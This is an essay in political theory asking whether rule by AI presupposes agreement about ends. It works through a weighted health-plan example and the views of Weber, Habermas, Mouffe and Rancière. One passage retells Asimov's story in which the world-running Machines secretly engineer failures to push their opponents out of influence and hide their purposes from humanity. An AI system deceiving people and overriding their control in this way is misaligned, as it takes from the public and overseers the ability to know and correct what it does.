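# Does rule by AI presuppose agreement about ends? The depoliticization objection

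## What the objection says and the terms it uses

The depoliticization objection is an argument in political theory against handing government to technical experts or machines. Its proponents observe that a society argues about what to aim at as well as how to get there, and they say expertise can answer only the second question. In their view, a government of experts or machines treats the whole argument as a problem with a best solution, and so suppresses legitimate disagreement and the moral change it sometimes brings about.

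The idea is older than modern AI. In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the philosopher Isaiah Berlin said that political theory depends on disagreement. Where people agree about ends, he argued, the remaining questions are "not political but technical", and "experts or machines" can settle them as engineers or doctors settle theirs. The prospect has since become less remote. In *Between technochauvinism and human-centrism* (2026, copyright 2020), the political scientists König and Wenzelburger cite a 2019 survey by Spain's IE University in which some 30 percent of respondents in countries such as Germany and the Netherlands could imagine smart machines replacing their politicians. They add that respondents may have been expressing dislike of politicians more than trust in machines.

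### Terms

An *end* is what a policy aims to achieve, and *means* are the ways of achieving it. For example, a government might hire surgeons (the means) to shorten hospital waits (the end). A *value judgment* is a judgment about what is good, right or more important, and facts alone do not settle it.

A computer can pursue an end only in numerical form. An optimizing system tries to maximize an *objective function*, a formula that scores outcomes. If the formula covers several goals, each has a *weight*, a number that sets how much it counts relative to the others. RadicalxChange's *Why I Am Not A Technocrat* (2019) describes how analysts usually turn ends into numbers. They start with an abstract goal such as human welfare, derive measurable targets from it, such as gross domestic product or health outcomes in a village, and apply optimization tools to those targets. Anything they leave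 out in effect has a weight of zero. Optimizers can then dismiss damage to it as an "externality", which is what The Ideas Letter's *The Cult of Optimization* accuses firms of doing when they pollute in pursuit of profit.

*Technocracy* is government in which technical experts, human or machine, make the binding decisions. Jańczuk (2026) recounts in *Threats and Opportunities of Technocracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* that an American movement adopted the word in the 1930s. The movement wanted engineers to run the economy and energy certificates to replace money. Some writers advocate the modern version, and others examine it sympathetically. In *A Shallow Defense of a Technocracy of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Henrik Skaug Sætra observes that few human activities fit the strengths of AI better than politics, which involves complex problems and masses of data. He then tests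 an AI technocracy against five objections from political theory.

*AI rule* here means any arrangement in which AI systems make binding public decisions or effectively settle them. The definition includes decisions that AI effectively settles because a human signature at the end may change little. According to *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making*, Polish clerks question fewer than 1 percent of an AI system's recommendations on allocating resources to maximize employment. That figure could reflect deference or good recommendations, but there is reason to doubt human review as a safeguard in either case. The Loop's *Wicked problems are not algorithmic puzzles* notes that review may come too late if an algorithm has already structured the options and defined the categories.

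*Depoliticization* is presenting or handling a contestable public choice as though it were not open to dispute. Political scientists often begin from Peter Burnham's narrower 2001 definition, a form of statecraft that places the political character of decision-making "at one remove". Wamsley (2024) calls this definition foundational in *Revisiting the theoretical foundations of depoliticisation*. Policy & Politics' *Rethinking Depoliticisation* calls this the governmental form, in which ministers delegate decisions to technocrats or arm's-length bodies, and distinguishes it from societal and discursive forms. The objection to AI rule concerns both delegation and language, since a ministry can hand a choice to a machine and also describe the result as a finding.

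### The argument in four premises

Set out explicitly, the argument runs as follows.

1. Optimizing requires a ranking of outcomes from better to worse.
2. Citizens reasonably disagree about the ranking.
3. Whoever fixes the ranking therefore settles a political question.
4. Presenting the result as technical hides that choice and removes the occasion to contest it.

If all four hold, rule by an optimizing system suppresses political disagreement whenever its operators present its outputs as technical.

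Premise 1 is close to a definition, since a program cannot return the best policy until someone has specified what counts as better. In *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, Rehak (2025) uses this point to argue that the hope that AI will find "apolitical" answers to world hunger is circular. People with this hope expect AI to deliver the settled goals that they would have needed before they could run it. König and Wenzelburger make the point in machine learning terms. A program that predicts loan defaults learns from "ground truth", meaning past loans whose outcome the bank already knows. There is no such record of good political decisions, because citizens dispute which ones were good.

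A small example shows how much hangs on the ranking. Suppose that a health ministry must choose among three plans, and that its analysts score each from 0 to 100 on short waits and on rural access. The objective function is

score = *w* × (short waits) + (1 − *w*) × (rural access),

where *w* is the weight on waits.

| Plan | Short waits | Rural access | Score at *w* = 0.7 | Score at *w* = 0.5 | Score at *w* = 0.3 |
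|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90 | 30 | **72** | 60 | 48 |
| Y | 60 | 65 | 61.5 | **62.5** | 63.5 |
| Z | 25 | 90 | 44.5 | 57.5 | **70.5** |

X wins when *w* is above about 0.54, Z wins when it is below about 0.42, and Y wins in between. The optimizer is equally competent in each case. Setting *w* at 0.5 is not neutral either, because the result depends on the scoring scale. If the analysts had scored rural access out of 50, halving every figure in that column, equal weights would have put X first. Adding the scores is also optional. A ministry that judged each plan by its worse score would choose Y without using a weight.

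An optimizer could still reject some plans in this example without ranking the two goals. A fourth plan that scored 20 on waits and 25 on access would lose to the other three at every weight. Some designers deliberately stop there. *Equity-Preserving Public Health Resource Allocation Using Multi-Objective Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a study with evidence from Thailand, keeps competing values separate instead of combining them into one score, and shows the trade-offs to the people who must deliberate about them. This approach avoids premise 1 only by leaving the decision unmade, so somebody still has to choose among X, Y and Z.

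The important word in premise 2 is "reasonably". A city resident waiting for a hip operation and a farmer two hours from a clinic may accept every forecast in the table and still want different weights, without either being mistaken. Technocrats have tended to deny this. Jańczuk, summarizing Robert Putnam's 1977 account of the technocratic mentality, lists among its features the belief that most conflicts come from misinformation and that reasoning can resolve them. If that were true, better information would draw everyone's *w* together. On some questions, called *valence issues*, nearly everyone does want the same outcome, such as less crime. König and Wenzelburger grant this but reply that trade-offs between shared goals remain. Algorithmic policing might reduce crime but also restrict civil liberties, and people who want both safety and liberty can rank them differently. So premise 2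 requires only that people still disagree enough to change which policy wins.

Premise 3 follows from the first two if a political question is one on which citizens disagree but need a common, binding answer. This holds whether a minister, a contractor or a programmer sets *w*. A system might also infer *w* from past budgets, in which case the ranking comes from past practice and perhaps nobody ever chose it.

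Premise 4 is a different sort of claim and by far the easiest to resist. The mathematics doesn't require a ministry to conceal its weights, and the ministry could publish them with the plan. *Artificial intelligence, rationalization, and the limits of control in the public sector* (2024), a paper on optimizing tax policy with AI, counts it as an advantage of the method that officials must state their ends explicitly, which opens them to public debate. Rehak, though a critic, nearly concedes the point. He writes that if an AI system calculated that a car-free city was optimal, people would immediately start arguing about how its makers had modeled the problem and which priorities they had programmed in. If he is right, the word "optimal" would do little to hide those choices.

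But publication answers only half of premise 4, the charge of concealment. Andrew Sorota addresses the other half in *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI*, where he writes that "a decision explained is still a decision imposed." A citizen who can read that *w* is 0.7 but cannot change it is better informed but has no more control over the decision. The tax-policy paper contains a similar warning that making such systems "fair, transparent, and accountable" may aggravate the tension with democratic values.

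### Three strengths of the claim

Whether AI rule presupposes agreement about ends depends on what "presupposes" means, which critics do not always specify. The claim has at least three readings, and they need very different kinds of support.

AI rule does not logically require agreement about ends, as the health plans show. At a weight of 0.7 the program returns X even in a country that is evenly split, and a dictator could run it against the wishes of the entire population. Berlin's remark can be mistaken for the claim that machines can settle public questions only if people agree about ends, but he held the converse, that if people agree about ends, only technical questions are left. A claim about justification may survive, namely that without agreement on the weight, nobody is entitled to defend the choice of X as merely technical.

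*AI rule requires someone to act as if there were agreement.* This is far more plausible, since a single objective function applies one ranking to people whose rankings differ. But a legislature does much the same when it adopts plan Y and imposes one trade-off on citizens who wanted others. König and Wenzelburger answer that democratic procedure leaves the losers free to contest the decision and later reverse it, so a vote settles what the government will do without implying that the dispute is over. The claim then depends on whether AI rule can offer an equivalent. Some defenders of AI rule would let voters set the ends and leave only the means to machines. Adherents of *agonism*, the view that democracy should give lasting conflict a legitimate form rather than try to end it, doubt that this would be enough.

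*AI rule tends over time to weaken disagreement.* This claim is causal, and it could be true even if people disagree fiercely when the system starts work. Sorota argues that people who get used to letting machines decide mundane matters will struggle to reassert control when the stakes rise. He compares them to Soviet citizens in the 1980s, many of whom, he says, were no longer familiar with deliberation by the time Gorbachev invited them to take part in it. The comparison is loose, because the Soviet state also punished dissent, which gave its citizens reasons for silence beyond lack of practice. Only years of observation could show whether convenience alone has such an effect.

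### A ruler that makes no mistakes

All three claims differ from the complaint that machines get things wrong. Suppose the ministry's model had overrated plan X, whose true score on waits was 50 instead of 90. At a weight of 0.7, X would then score 44 and Y would win. Better data would correct that error, but no data would correct the weight itself. Many of the best-known scandals are about error, including the Dutch welfare system that, as Sorota recalls, led to false accusations of fraud against more than 20,000 families. These scandals are good reasons to build better systems or not to use bad ones, but a defender of AI rule can accept all of those reasons.

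Critics intend the depoliticization objection to hold even against a faultless system. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) distinguishes the challenge of designing better algorithms, on which research is making progress, from that of safeguarding institutions in which people argue, reconsider and push back against their superiors. Even the best algorithms imaginable would not address the second challenge. On this account, improving the systems may make matters worse, because the pressure to deploy them more widely grows as they get better.

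In "The Evitable Conflict", a story in *I, Robot*, Isaac Asimov (1950) imagined faultless rule by machines. Four great computers, the Machines, run the world economy under a law that forbids them to harm humanity. War, famine and unemployment are gone, and the old quarrel over who should own the means of production no longer matters. The World Co-ordinator, Stephen Byerley, notices small failures, such as a surplus of steel and a late canal, and suspects sabotage by an anti-Machine society. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin infers instead that the Machines are causing the failures deliberately, to ease their opponents out of positions of influence. When Byerley protests that mankind "has lost its own say in its future," Calvin answers that it never really had one.

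Calvin asks Byerley what harms humanity and suggests economic dislocation "most of all". He agrees in two words, and that settles the ranking of ends. Later she wonders whether humanity's ultimate good might be a pastoral civilization, a caste society or anarchy, and concludes that only the Machines know. She denies premise 2 by treating the choice between caste and anarchy as a question with a correct answer that humans lack the data to find. The story is not evidence about real systems. It also doesn't isolate the loss of politics, because the Machines keep their purposes secret, and a reader's unease may owe as much to that deception.

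### Where the two sides part

The two sides disagree on five points, and evidence bears on each. The first is whether technical policy models already contain value judgments, so that ends and means can't be cleanly separated. The second is whether people can choose between conflicting standards of fairness for an algorithm on technical grounds alone, or must use other grounds. The third is how much people disagree about ends, as opposed to facts. The fourth is whether moral change has depended on dissent and law-breaking of a kind that an optimizing government would prevent. The fifth is whether automating public decisions has in practice taken the politics out of them, or has only given people something new to fight about.

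## Weber and Habermas on science, values and technocratic politics

The claim that experts can answer only part of a political question owes much to *Science as a Vocation* (Weber 1919), a lecture that the German sociologist Max Weber gave to students in Munich towards the end of the First World War. Weber thought science could offer a good deal to someone deciding how to act. Once a person has taken a stand on a social question, a scientist can explain which means it requires, and the person may find those means unacceptable. The scientist can also explain what side effects to expect and which basic outlooks on life are consistent with the stand, but can't tell the person which outlook to adopt.

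In the earlier health ministry example, an analyst who kept to Weber's limits would report that plan X shortens waits and leaves rural patients far from care. If the minister had promised every district equal access, she might add that he couldn't consistently set *w* at 0.7. She would let him decide whether equal access matters more than short waits.

Weber had two reasons for stopping there. The first was fairness in the lecture room. Students had to attend for the sake of their careers and had to keep quiet, so a professor who preached politics faced no opposition. Weber thought the most unfair method was to let "the facts speak for themselves", which is close to the charge in premise 4 against a ministry that presents its weights as findings. The second reason was that ultimate values conflict and no science can reconcile them. He said that nobody could refute the Sermon on the Mount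 scientifically. One person sees dignity in turning the other cheek, while another believes that if he fails to resist evil, he shares the blame when it wins. Weber compared such values to ancient gods whose struggle with one another never ends.

These examples illustrate the conflict but don't prove that it is permanent. Other kinds of argument may settle some disputes that observation and calculation cannot. Premise 2 doesn't require the conflict to be permanent, but Weber's claim of permanence still matters, because if nobody can reason about ultimate ends, choosing among them is a bare act of will. It is then hard to say why public debate would lead to better choices than a dictator or a coin toss.

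Both sides of the argument over technocracy can use Weber's distinction. Critics infer that an expert who sets *w* is no longer acting as an expert. Defenders of a division of labor infer that voters should set *w* and leave the rest to the experts. Weber gave the defenders some encouragement, since he allowed scientists to argue for a policy when the end was "firmly given" and observed that a technician usually works toward an end already set for him.

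Yet his account also suggests why the handover is difficult. Voters who ask for shorter waits may change their minds on learning that the cheapest way to get them is to close rural maternity wards. Any discovery about means or side effects can reopen the question of ends, so voters can't give their instructions just once. The division of labor requires experts to keep telling voters what they find, and voters to keep listening.

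### Schelsky's technical state

Some postwar German thinkers doubted that voters would have much left to decide. Voskuhl (2014), in *Emancipation in the Industrial Age*, cites the historian Dirk van Laak on a pragmatic current of West German conservatism that embraced modern technology and central planning. The sociologist Helmut Schelsky (1961) expressed a strong form of this doubt about voters in *Der Mensch in der wissenschaftlichen Zivilisation* (roughly, "Humanity in Scientific Civilization").

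Greven (1987), in *"Technischer Staat" als Ideologie und Utopie*, quotes the central passage from Schelsky. Schelsky wrote that rule used to mean the power of some people over others. In what he called the technical state, *Sachgesetzlichkeiten*, the constraints inherent in the subject matter, replace political norms and laws. Nobody can enact these constraints by political decision or understand them as expressions of a worldview. Democracy loses its classical substance because factual constraints replace the political will of the people.

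Schelsky offered this as a diagnosis of the coming age, and its appeal is obvious. Drivers don't regard the weight limit on a bridge as tyranny by the engineer who calculated it. If every public decision were like that limit, nobody would be giving orders to anyone else. Schelsky also thought that people produce the constraints themselves, through their own science and work.

Greven thinks the thesis is wrong about technology as well as politics. Technical problems normally have several solutions, and when someone claims to have found the single best one, that solution is often only the most profitable one under existing conditions. Engineers can at least compare solutions by shared measures, such as energy use, but citizens have no common measure for values. Every society must also decide which values will bind its members and how to distribute scarce goods, and Greven finds no argument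 in the writing on the technical state that technology has ended conflict over either. He says, for example, that the private car became dominant through a mixture of social values and political decisions, not because any law of engineering required it.

Greven suggests two reasons why the thesis appealed to so many people. Those in power describe their choices as the only ones that fit the facts in order to protect those choices from criticism. Most other people find that politics reaches into their lives without anyone asking their opinion, so the idea of an impersonal process seems true to them. Greven sees the same move among radical critics of technology in the 1980s, some of whom argued that incalculable or irreversible risks were a new category of problem, which ordinary politics had no right to decide. He doesn't deny the dangers, but he answers that somebody still has to decide.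 The depoliticization objection therefore applies to some opponents of technology as well as to its enthusiasts.

If Greven is right, the technical state has never existed, so critics of technocracy can't complain that experts have removed politics from government, though they can still object when officials make political choices and call them technical.

### Three models of politicians and experts

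The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas rejected both Weber's view that politics rests on a bare choice between values and Schelsky's view that technical constraints determine policy. His 1963 essay "The Scientization of Politics and Public Opinion" described three ways in which science and politics can work together. *Habermas' Models of Decisionism, Technocracy and Pragmatism in Times of Governance* (Sager 2007) summarizes them, and the health ministry can illustrate them.

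In the *decisionistic* model, politicians rule over a professional administration and know little science themselves. The minister sets *w* at 0.7 because she believes in short waits, and her analysts work out that plan X follows. Citizens approve or reject her at the next election. This is roughly Weber's separation as a form of government. Its weakness is that it has no place for a discussion of *w* that might change her mind or the voters'.

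In the *technocratic* model, a specialized and scientifically informed administration dominates the politicians. For example, the analysts announce that the health system needs *w* = 0.7, and the minister signs. A politician earns legitimacy by finding good advice and following it. But the analysts' advice already depends on goals. If they aim at growth, stability or security, they have assumed a particular kind of it, for some people more than others, and they treat that assumption as an objective necessity.

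In the *pragmatistic* model, expert findings change what people want and people's wants change what experts investigate, with neither side giving the orders. Suppose the analysts publish all three plans and rural voters reject them all, asking instead for mobile clinics. The analysts find that the clinics would cost less than expected, and some city voters who had wanted plan X decide they can afford to be generous. The decisionistic and technocratic models leave out this mutual influence because both treat the aims as fixed before any discussion starts. But the pragmatistic model needs a public that actually discusses things, and much of the criticism of Habermas concerns whether such a public exists.

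Sager also tested the models against alcohol prevention in Switzerland. The cantons have wide powers in this field and use them very differently, so they can be compared. He surveyed them in writing and assessed the design of their policies and their output, meaning the services they provided. Cantons where administrators dominated had broad and adequate policy designs. Output was higher where either scientists or politicians had a lot of influence. The best overall arrangement combined administrative dominance with strong ties to the scientific community.

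That arrangement is closer to the technocratic model than to the other two, and a defender of technocracy can fairly cite it against critics who assume that policy must get worse when experts gain influence. Still, Switzerland has only 26 cantons, Sager himself called the effort exploratory, and a survey of this kind can't show that the arrangement caused the results. The survey also doesn't measure what worried Habermas, because a canton could provide excellent services while its citizens had no part in deciding what the services were for.

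### Why people accept technocracy

The three models don't explain why a democratic public would put up with the technocratic one. Habermas offered an explanation in "Technology and Science as 'Ideology'" (1968) and covered the same themes that year in a lecture at a summer school in Yugoslavia, *Some Conditions for Revolutionizing Late Capitalist Societies*. He began the lecture with how governments justify themselves. Under liberal capitalism, the market supplied the justification, since people supposedly exchanged things of equal value there, free from domination. That defense collapsed once states began to intervene constantly to keep the economy stable. Governments couldn't return to the authority of tradition either, so they promised secure jobs, stable incomes and a fair chance to get ahead through school.

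A government that depends on this promise spends its effort preventing breakdowns. Habermas called such problems *technical*, because the goals are fixed and only the choice of means is open. He contrasted them with *practical* questions, which concern the norms people should live by together. Voskuhl points out that the word "practical" is misleading, since in ordinary English it means something close to what Habermas meant by "technical". The contrast rests on a distinction between *work*, in which people act on the world to get a result, and *interaction*, in which they deal with one another under norms that both sides understand.

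Officials don't need a public debate to solve technical problems. They even have reason to avoid one, since citizens might question the arrangements, such as private control of capital, that make these problems look technical. Habermas therefore concluded that the new politics "requires a depoliticization of the mass of the population".

But the public must also find this plausible, and in Habermas's view science and technology serve as an ideology that makes it so. Once economic growth depends on research, technical progress seems to follow its own logic, and politics seems forced to adapt. Schelsky's thesis describes that appearance, but Habermas replied that social interests still determine the direction and pace of technical progress. He called the mistaken outlook *technocratic consciousness*. People who share it can accept that elections only decide which team of leaders will run the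 administration.

Oraldi (2023), in *Technology and Society in Habermas' Early Social Theory*, explains why Habermas thought this ideology harder to criticize than earlier ones. Bourgeois ideology contained an image of just dealings between free people, which critics could hold society to. Technocratic consciousness offers only efficiency, with no image of the good life. Habermas feared it would end in a society that ran itself like a machine, in which humanity the maker, *homo faber*, became something manufactured, *homo fabricatus*.

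This account supplies the motive that premise 4 lacked. A government that earns loyalty through results has little to gain from reopening the question of which results to pursue. Habermas also predicted that such a government would be vulnerable, because it could justify itself only by pointing to the troubles it prevented. He saw the student movement as a possible source of change, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* records that he also called its militant side "pernicious".

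A quiet public may suit a state that manages the economy, but that doesn't show that the public is quiet or that the state made it so. The public was not quiet in 1968, as Habermas knew. He said the racial conflict in the United States could reach the point of explosions like civil war. He argued that open conflict tends to break out at the margins, over interests whose neglect doesn't endanger the economic system, while the conflict between classes stays latent. That may be true, but it makes the theory hard to test, since both calm and most kinds of protest would fit it. Habermas gave a persuasive account of why governments might want to depoliticize their choices, but we need evidence about particular policies to know whether they succeed.

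### Whether technology is neutral

One criticism of Habermas is that he depoliticizes technology himself. In the 1968 essay, he developed his position in opposition to Herbert Marcuse, an older member of the same Frankfurt School of critical theory. Marcuse held that technology is a historical project that expresses what a society's ruling interests intend to do with people and things, so a different society could build a radically different technology. Habermas thought technology was a project of the whole human species. As Oraldi explains his account, tools take over the work of the body. Spectacles improve sight, hammers add strength, and washing machines replace washing by hand. These functions serve a general human interest in controlling the environment and don't belong to any one class.

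The philosopher Andrew Feenberg, in his 1996 article "Marcuse or Habermas", replied that Habermas's theory makes technology look neutral. If instruments serve only humanity in general, a critic cannot identify the particular interests that shaped any one of them. Feenberg argued that acting on the world is a social activity, in which values influence the means as well as the ends. When designers have built a bias into a device and everyone takes it for granted, Habermas's theory rules out the kind of criticism that could expose it.

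Suppose that the health ministry's analysts measure waits from the day a family doctor refers a patient to hospital. The figures then leave out people who can't get an appointment with a family doctor, before anyone has argued about the weight *w*. Even an open public debate about *w* would miss the choice that mattered most to these people. Feenberg's criticism therefore threatens both Habermas's philosophy and any scheme in which voters set the ends and trust experts to supply neutral means.

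Oraldi partly defends Habermas. He agrees that the theory goes wrong, but says the mistake is equating technology with technical rationality, the mere matching of means to ends. One can believe that people have always used tools to control their surroundings and still ask whose interests shaped a given tool. He adds that Feenberg himself relies on a "basic technical relation" that holds throughout history.

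This repair seems right, and it does not weaken the depoliticization objection. But it requires Habermas's followers to look inside technical systems, which he rarely did. According to Voskuhl, Habermas's idea of modern science was already at least two generations out of date in 1968, and he had no sustained exchange with the historians and sociologists who were studying how scientists and engineers actually worked.

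### The missing public debate

The other main criticism is that Habermas contrasts technocracy with a kind of public debate that hardly exists. His own first major book, *The Structural Transformation of the Public Sphere* (1962), gave critics evidence for this. It traced the ideal of open, critical discussion among equals to 18th-century salons, then described how commercial mass media turned ideas into commodities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even the salons probably never fully realized the ideal. Cook (2001), in *The Talking Cure in Habermas's Republic*, concedes that Habermas's remedy may seem hopelessly idealistic, because only a far more democratic system than today's would give all citizens a real chance to debate at length the issues that affect them.

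Habermas conceded much of this. In *Communication Theory*, Habermas (2006) acknowledged that the deliberative model of democracy seemed to illustrate a widening gap between political ideals and empirical research, although he tried to show that the model could still be applied. In a later essay on the public sphere, he conjectured that people who rely exclusively on social media increasingly talk in fragmented, closed-off circles, which would endanger a precondition for forming public opinion through deliberation. Some researchers have tried to use technology to support such deliberation, and one AI system for mediating between opposing views is named after him.

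The criticism weakens the pragmatistic model as a description of how democracies work. It weakens the case against technocracy less, since a society with little public debate doesn't get more of it by handing decisions to experts. But if parties, lobbyists and a distracted electorate now settle *w* between them, a defender of technocracy can ask what citizens would lose. Habermas could answer that they would lose the chance to do better, which is worth something, though less than a working debate. The political theorist Chantal Mouffe rejects his ideal for a different reason, that it aims at consensus.

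## The case that political conflict cannot and should not be removed

Habermas thought the obstacles to his ideal of free public debate were practical, such as people's inability to set aside their own interests entirely. Mouffe (2000), in *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism*, replies that the ideal itself makes no sense. People can reason together only because they already share habits and ways of judging, and an impartial debate would require them to give these up.

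Her argument draws on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, who held that people can communicate only if they agree on how to apply definitions as well as on the definitions themselves. Two members of a hospital board might both accept that treatment should go first to those in greatest need, but one might judge need by pain and the other by lost years of life. A procedure for ranking patients by need would have to adopt one of these judgments or some mixture. Mouffe concludes that no procedure is purely neutral. If she is right, the health ministry can't avoid the dispute over the weight *w* by finding an impartial method for choosing weights.

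### Enemies and adversaries

The central claim of Mouffe's agonism is that every consensus excludes someone. Where values conflict and reason can't rank them, a debate ends only because somebody decides to end it, and that decision shuts out options that other people had good reasons to want. She took this point from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who supported the Nazis and who thought that politics consists of dividing friends from enemies. Mouffe (2005), in *On the Political*, defends her use of him by arguing that a theorist's intellectual force matters more than his moral qualities. She rejects his view that liberal democracy is doomed, because she thinks democracy can tame antagonism even though it can't eliminate it.

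It does so by turning enemies into *adversaries*. People try to destroy an enemy, but they fight an adversary's ideas while accepting his right to defend them. *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026) points out that for Mouffe the test is whether people uphold an opponent's right to take part, however heated the exchange. Adversaries share a commitment to liberty and equality but disagree about what these require, and Mouffe doesn't expect argument to resolve the disagreement. She compares accepting an adversary's view to a conversion and calls compromises "temporary respites" in a continuing confrontation.

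Suppose the health minister chooses plan X. On this account, no principle compelled her choice, and it excludes what rural voters wanted. Mouffe insists that people who close a debate should never refuse responsibility for doing so by invoking general rules or principles. A minister who says that the optimizer selected X does exactly that, even if she has published the weight. But she could take responsibility for the choice and still use the optimizer. An agonist who objects to the optimizer itself needs a further argument about what happens to the losing side.

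### The post-political

Mouffe calls the belief that Western societies have outgrown partisan conflict and can now reach consensus through dialogue *post-political*. She disagrees with it, writing that "political questions are not mere technical issues to be solved by experts", because they require a choice between conflicting alternatives. She blames the dominant kind of liberalism for obscuring this, though she exempts a few liberals, including Berlin. Attac France, which campaigns against financial globalization, has published a similar complaint that politics has become a technique, reserved for experts, for managing the established order.

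Mouffe's main example is Britain's New Labour government under Tony Blair, which claimed to have found a third way beyond left and right. The sociologist Anthony Giddens, who supplied much of the theory, hoped for policies from which everyone would gain. Mouffe (2000), in *The Democratic Paradox*, replies that serious reforms have losers. She notes, citing the writer Anna Coote, that women could gain political strength only if men gave up some of theirs, and that New Labour wanted no losers. She also objects to politicians who present globalization as a fate everyone must accept. In her view, technology made globalization possible, but political decisions brought it about. Her argument is close to Greven's reply to Schelsky about the private car.

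She also argues that when the main parties offer no real alternatives, conflict persists but forms around religious, nationalist or ethnic identities, and right-wing populist parties can present themselves as the only opposition to the establishment. People also begin to treat political disputes as struggles between good and evil, she adds, and can then see their opponents only as enemies.

Mouffe's account of why populists did well in the 1990s is plausible, but her evidence is a series of examples. Immigration or the loss of industrial jobs might explain the same successes, and separating these causes would require comparing countries where the parties converged with countries where they did not. The United States is a difficult case for her theory. She cited Bill Clinton's habit of borrowing Republican ideas as a cause of the empty, scandal-ridden politics of his presidency, but the two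 American parties have since moved much further apart, and hostility between their supporters has grown. She could answer that they now fight in moral terms instead of political ones. But then her theory would predict antagonism whether parties converge or diverge, unless she can specify in advance which disputes are properly political.

Suppose that both main parties adopt the ministry's program with *w* at 0.7 and campaign only over who would run it more efficiently. Elections continue, but the farmer two hours from a clinic has nobody to vote for, and if Mouffe is right, a party that attacks the other two as a single elite will look attractive to him. The parties could avoid this by campaigning for different weights, but the choice would still be narrow. A party that wanted to bring private hospitals into public ownership couldn't express its program as a value of *w*, because none of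 the three plans includes that change. Mouffe wants elections to be about such alternatives too, and she criticizes the European left for no longer offering one to neoliberalism.

### Rancière on who counts

The French philosopher Jacques Rancière gives a different account of what technical government removes. According to Millénaire 3's French summary, his book *Disagreement* (1995) responds to the disenchanted opinion that there is little to deliberate about. Rancière uses *police* to mean most of what other people call politics, including administration and the distribution of roles. A police order divides a community into parts, assigns each a place and a function, and determines whose utterances count as speech about common affairs. Those in charge hear anyone else's complaints only as noise.

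For Rancière, politics happens when people who have no recognized part in the community act as the equals of everyone else, and so show that the existing count of who belongs was wrong. *Reading Ranciere's Disagreement Today* (Shaw, 2018) summarizes it as a practice of *dissensus* enacted in the name of equality. Dissensus goes deeper than a difference of opinion, since the two sides don't agree on who is a party to the dispute. The Hannah Arendt Center's *Jacques Ranciere and Hannah Arendt on Democratic Politics* (2012) quotes Rancière as saying that democracy keeps reopening this dissensus and that the practice of ruling "relentlessly plugs" it.

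Suppose that seasonal farm workers without papers appear in no patient register. Like the patients who couldn't get an appointment with a family doctor, they are missing from the ministry's figures, whatever the value of *w*. If they gathered outside a clinic and demanded treatment, they would be objecting that the ministry hadn't counted them at all, rather than asking it to give them a larger weight. A ministry that believed its data covered everyone would probably think their protest was a mistake.

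The ministry might believe the workers and add a column to its table. Rancière would see this as a gain with a drawback. Eurozine's *On Jacques Rancière* explains that when a government turns political conflict into regulated competition, it draws those who had no part into the police order as one more part among many. The ministry would still decide who got the next column. Mouffe thinks technocracy deprives people of a choice between real alternatives, which two parties with different programs could restore. Rancière thinks it deprives them of the power to dispute who and what counts, which two such parties might not restore because they could share the same faulty count.

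Rancière's theory is less damaging to AI rule than it first appears. The interview *Democracies against democracy* (2014) quotes his remark that politics in the full sense "is rare". If that is true, human ministries are also police, in his sense, almost all the time, and replacing one with a machine would usually remove no politics. An objection based on Rancière has to show that machines would make the rare political interruptions harder. They might, because a program can respond only to what its inputs record, whereas a clerk can see that the man at her counter is ill even if her form has no box for illness. But clerks have also long turned away people without papers.

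### Honig and Connolly on what a settlement leaves over

The political theorists Bonnie Honig and William Connolly defend a milder agonism. In *Political Theory and the Displacement of Politics*, Honig argues that every political settlement leaves *remainders* that it can't do full justice to. She accepts that politics has to establish order as well as disturb it, but she thinks even a good order should stay open to challenge from the people it fits badly.

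Plan Y, the compromise between short waits and rural access, illustrates Honig's point. It may be the fairest of the three, but it scores only 60 on waits, and some patients will get their operations too late. In a program that maximizes a weighted sum, gains elsewhere offset their loss. In Honig's view, the ministry still owes these patients something even if it made the best available choice. It should hear their case, and the hearing should be able to change the plan.

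Connolly asks citizens for *agonistic respect*, which means engaging opponents while admitting that one's own deepest commitments are open to dispute. It is hard to say what the equivalent would be in an optimizer. A designer could write the program to treat *w* as uncertain and update its estimate from evidence about what people want. But this would make *w* an undiscovered fact, whereas Connolly's citizen already knows what she believes and still accepts that others may reasonably reject it.

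A government could meet much of what Honig and Connolly ask with appeals, regular reviews and an expiry date on the weight it gives each goal, so they ask less of a ruler who optimizes than Mouffe or Rancière does. Mouffe thinks they ask too little. She writes that their theories leave open the possibility that politics could, under certain conditions, coincide completely with ethics. This criticism seems odd in Honig's case, since she holds that every settlement leaves remainders, which means none can be completely just.

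### How much agreement agonism needs

Mouffe accuses others of relying on consensus, but she relies on some herself. In her account, adversaries must share an allegiance to liberty and equality, and they need consensus on the institutions that make up democracy. In Electra's *Agonistic Democracy and Populism*, she adds that people who reject these terms remain enemies and can't take part in the agonistic struggle.

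The theorist Andrew Knops has turned this into a dilemma. If adversaries share basic principles, it is unclear why argument could never bring them to agree, but if they don't, it is unclear how enemies could ever become adversaries.

Mouffe's answer to the first half is that people share the principles only under conflicting interpretations, which she calls a "conflictual consensus". For example, one person may take equality in health care to mean equal access for every district, while another takes it to mean equal waits for every patient, and they can't work out what *w* should be from the word "equality" alone. The reply shows that shared principles don't guarantee agreement, but it doesn't establish her stronger claim that no rational resolution exists. She largely accepts the second half. Every democracy limits the views it treats as legitimate, and she asks only that it acknowledge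 these limits as political decisions and not present them as requirements of reason. This acknowledgement is honest, but it gives the people outside the limits only an accurate description of their position.

Another critic, Eva Erman, argues that conflict depends on deliberation. Two sides must understand each other's claims well enough to know that they disagree, and they reach this understanding by exchanging reasons. Mouffe can accept much of this, because she too starts from shared ways of judging. She and Habermas then disagree only about how far argument can move people who already understand each other toward agreement, and this may well vary between disputes.

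If agonistic democracy also presupposes some agreement about ends, critics can't condemn AI rule merely for doing so. A defender of AI rule might propose programming liberty and equality as fixed constraints and letting the machine optimize within them. Mouffe could reply that disagreement over what the two words mean is "the stuff of democratic politics", and that a programmer would have to settle it before writing any constraints. Constitutional courts face a similar problem, and Mouffe complains that societies increasingly expect judges to resolve conflicts that citizens should fight out politically. The dispute is therefore about how much a government may fix in advance and who can reopen it.

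### Decisions and domination

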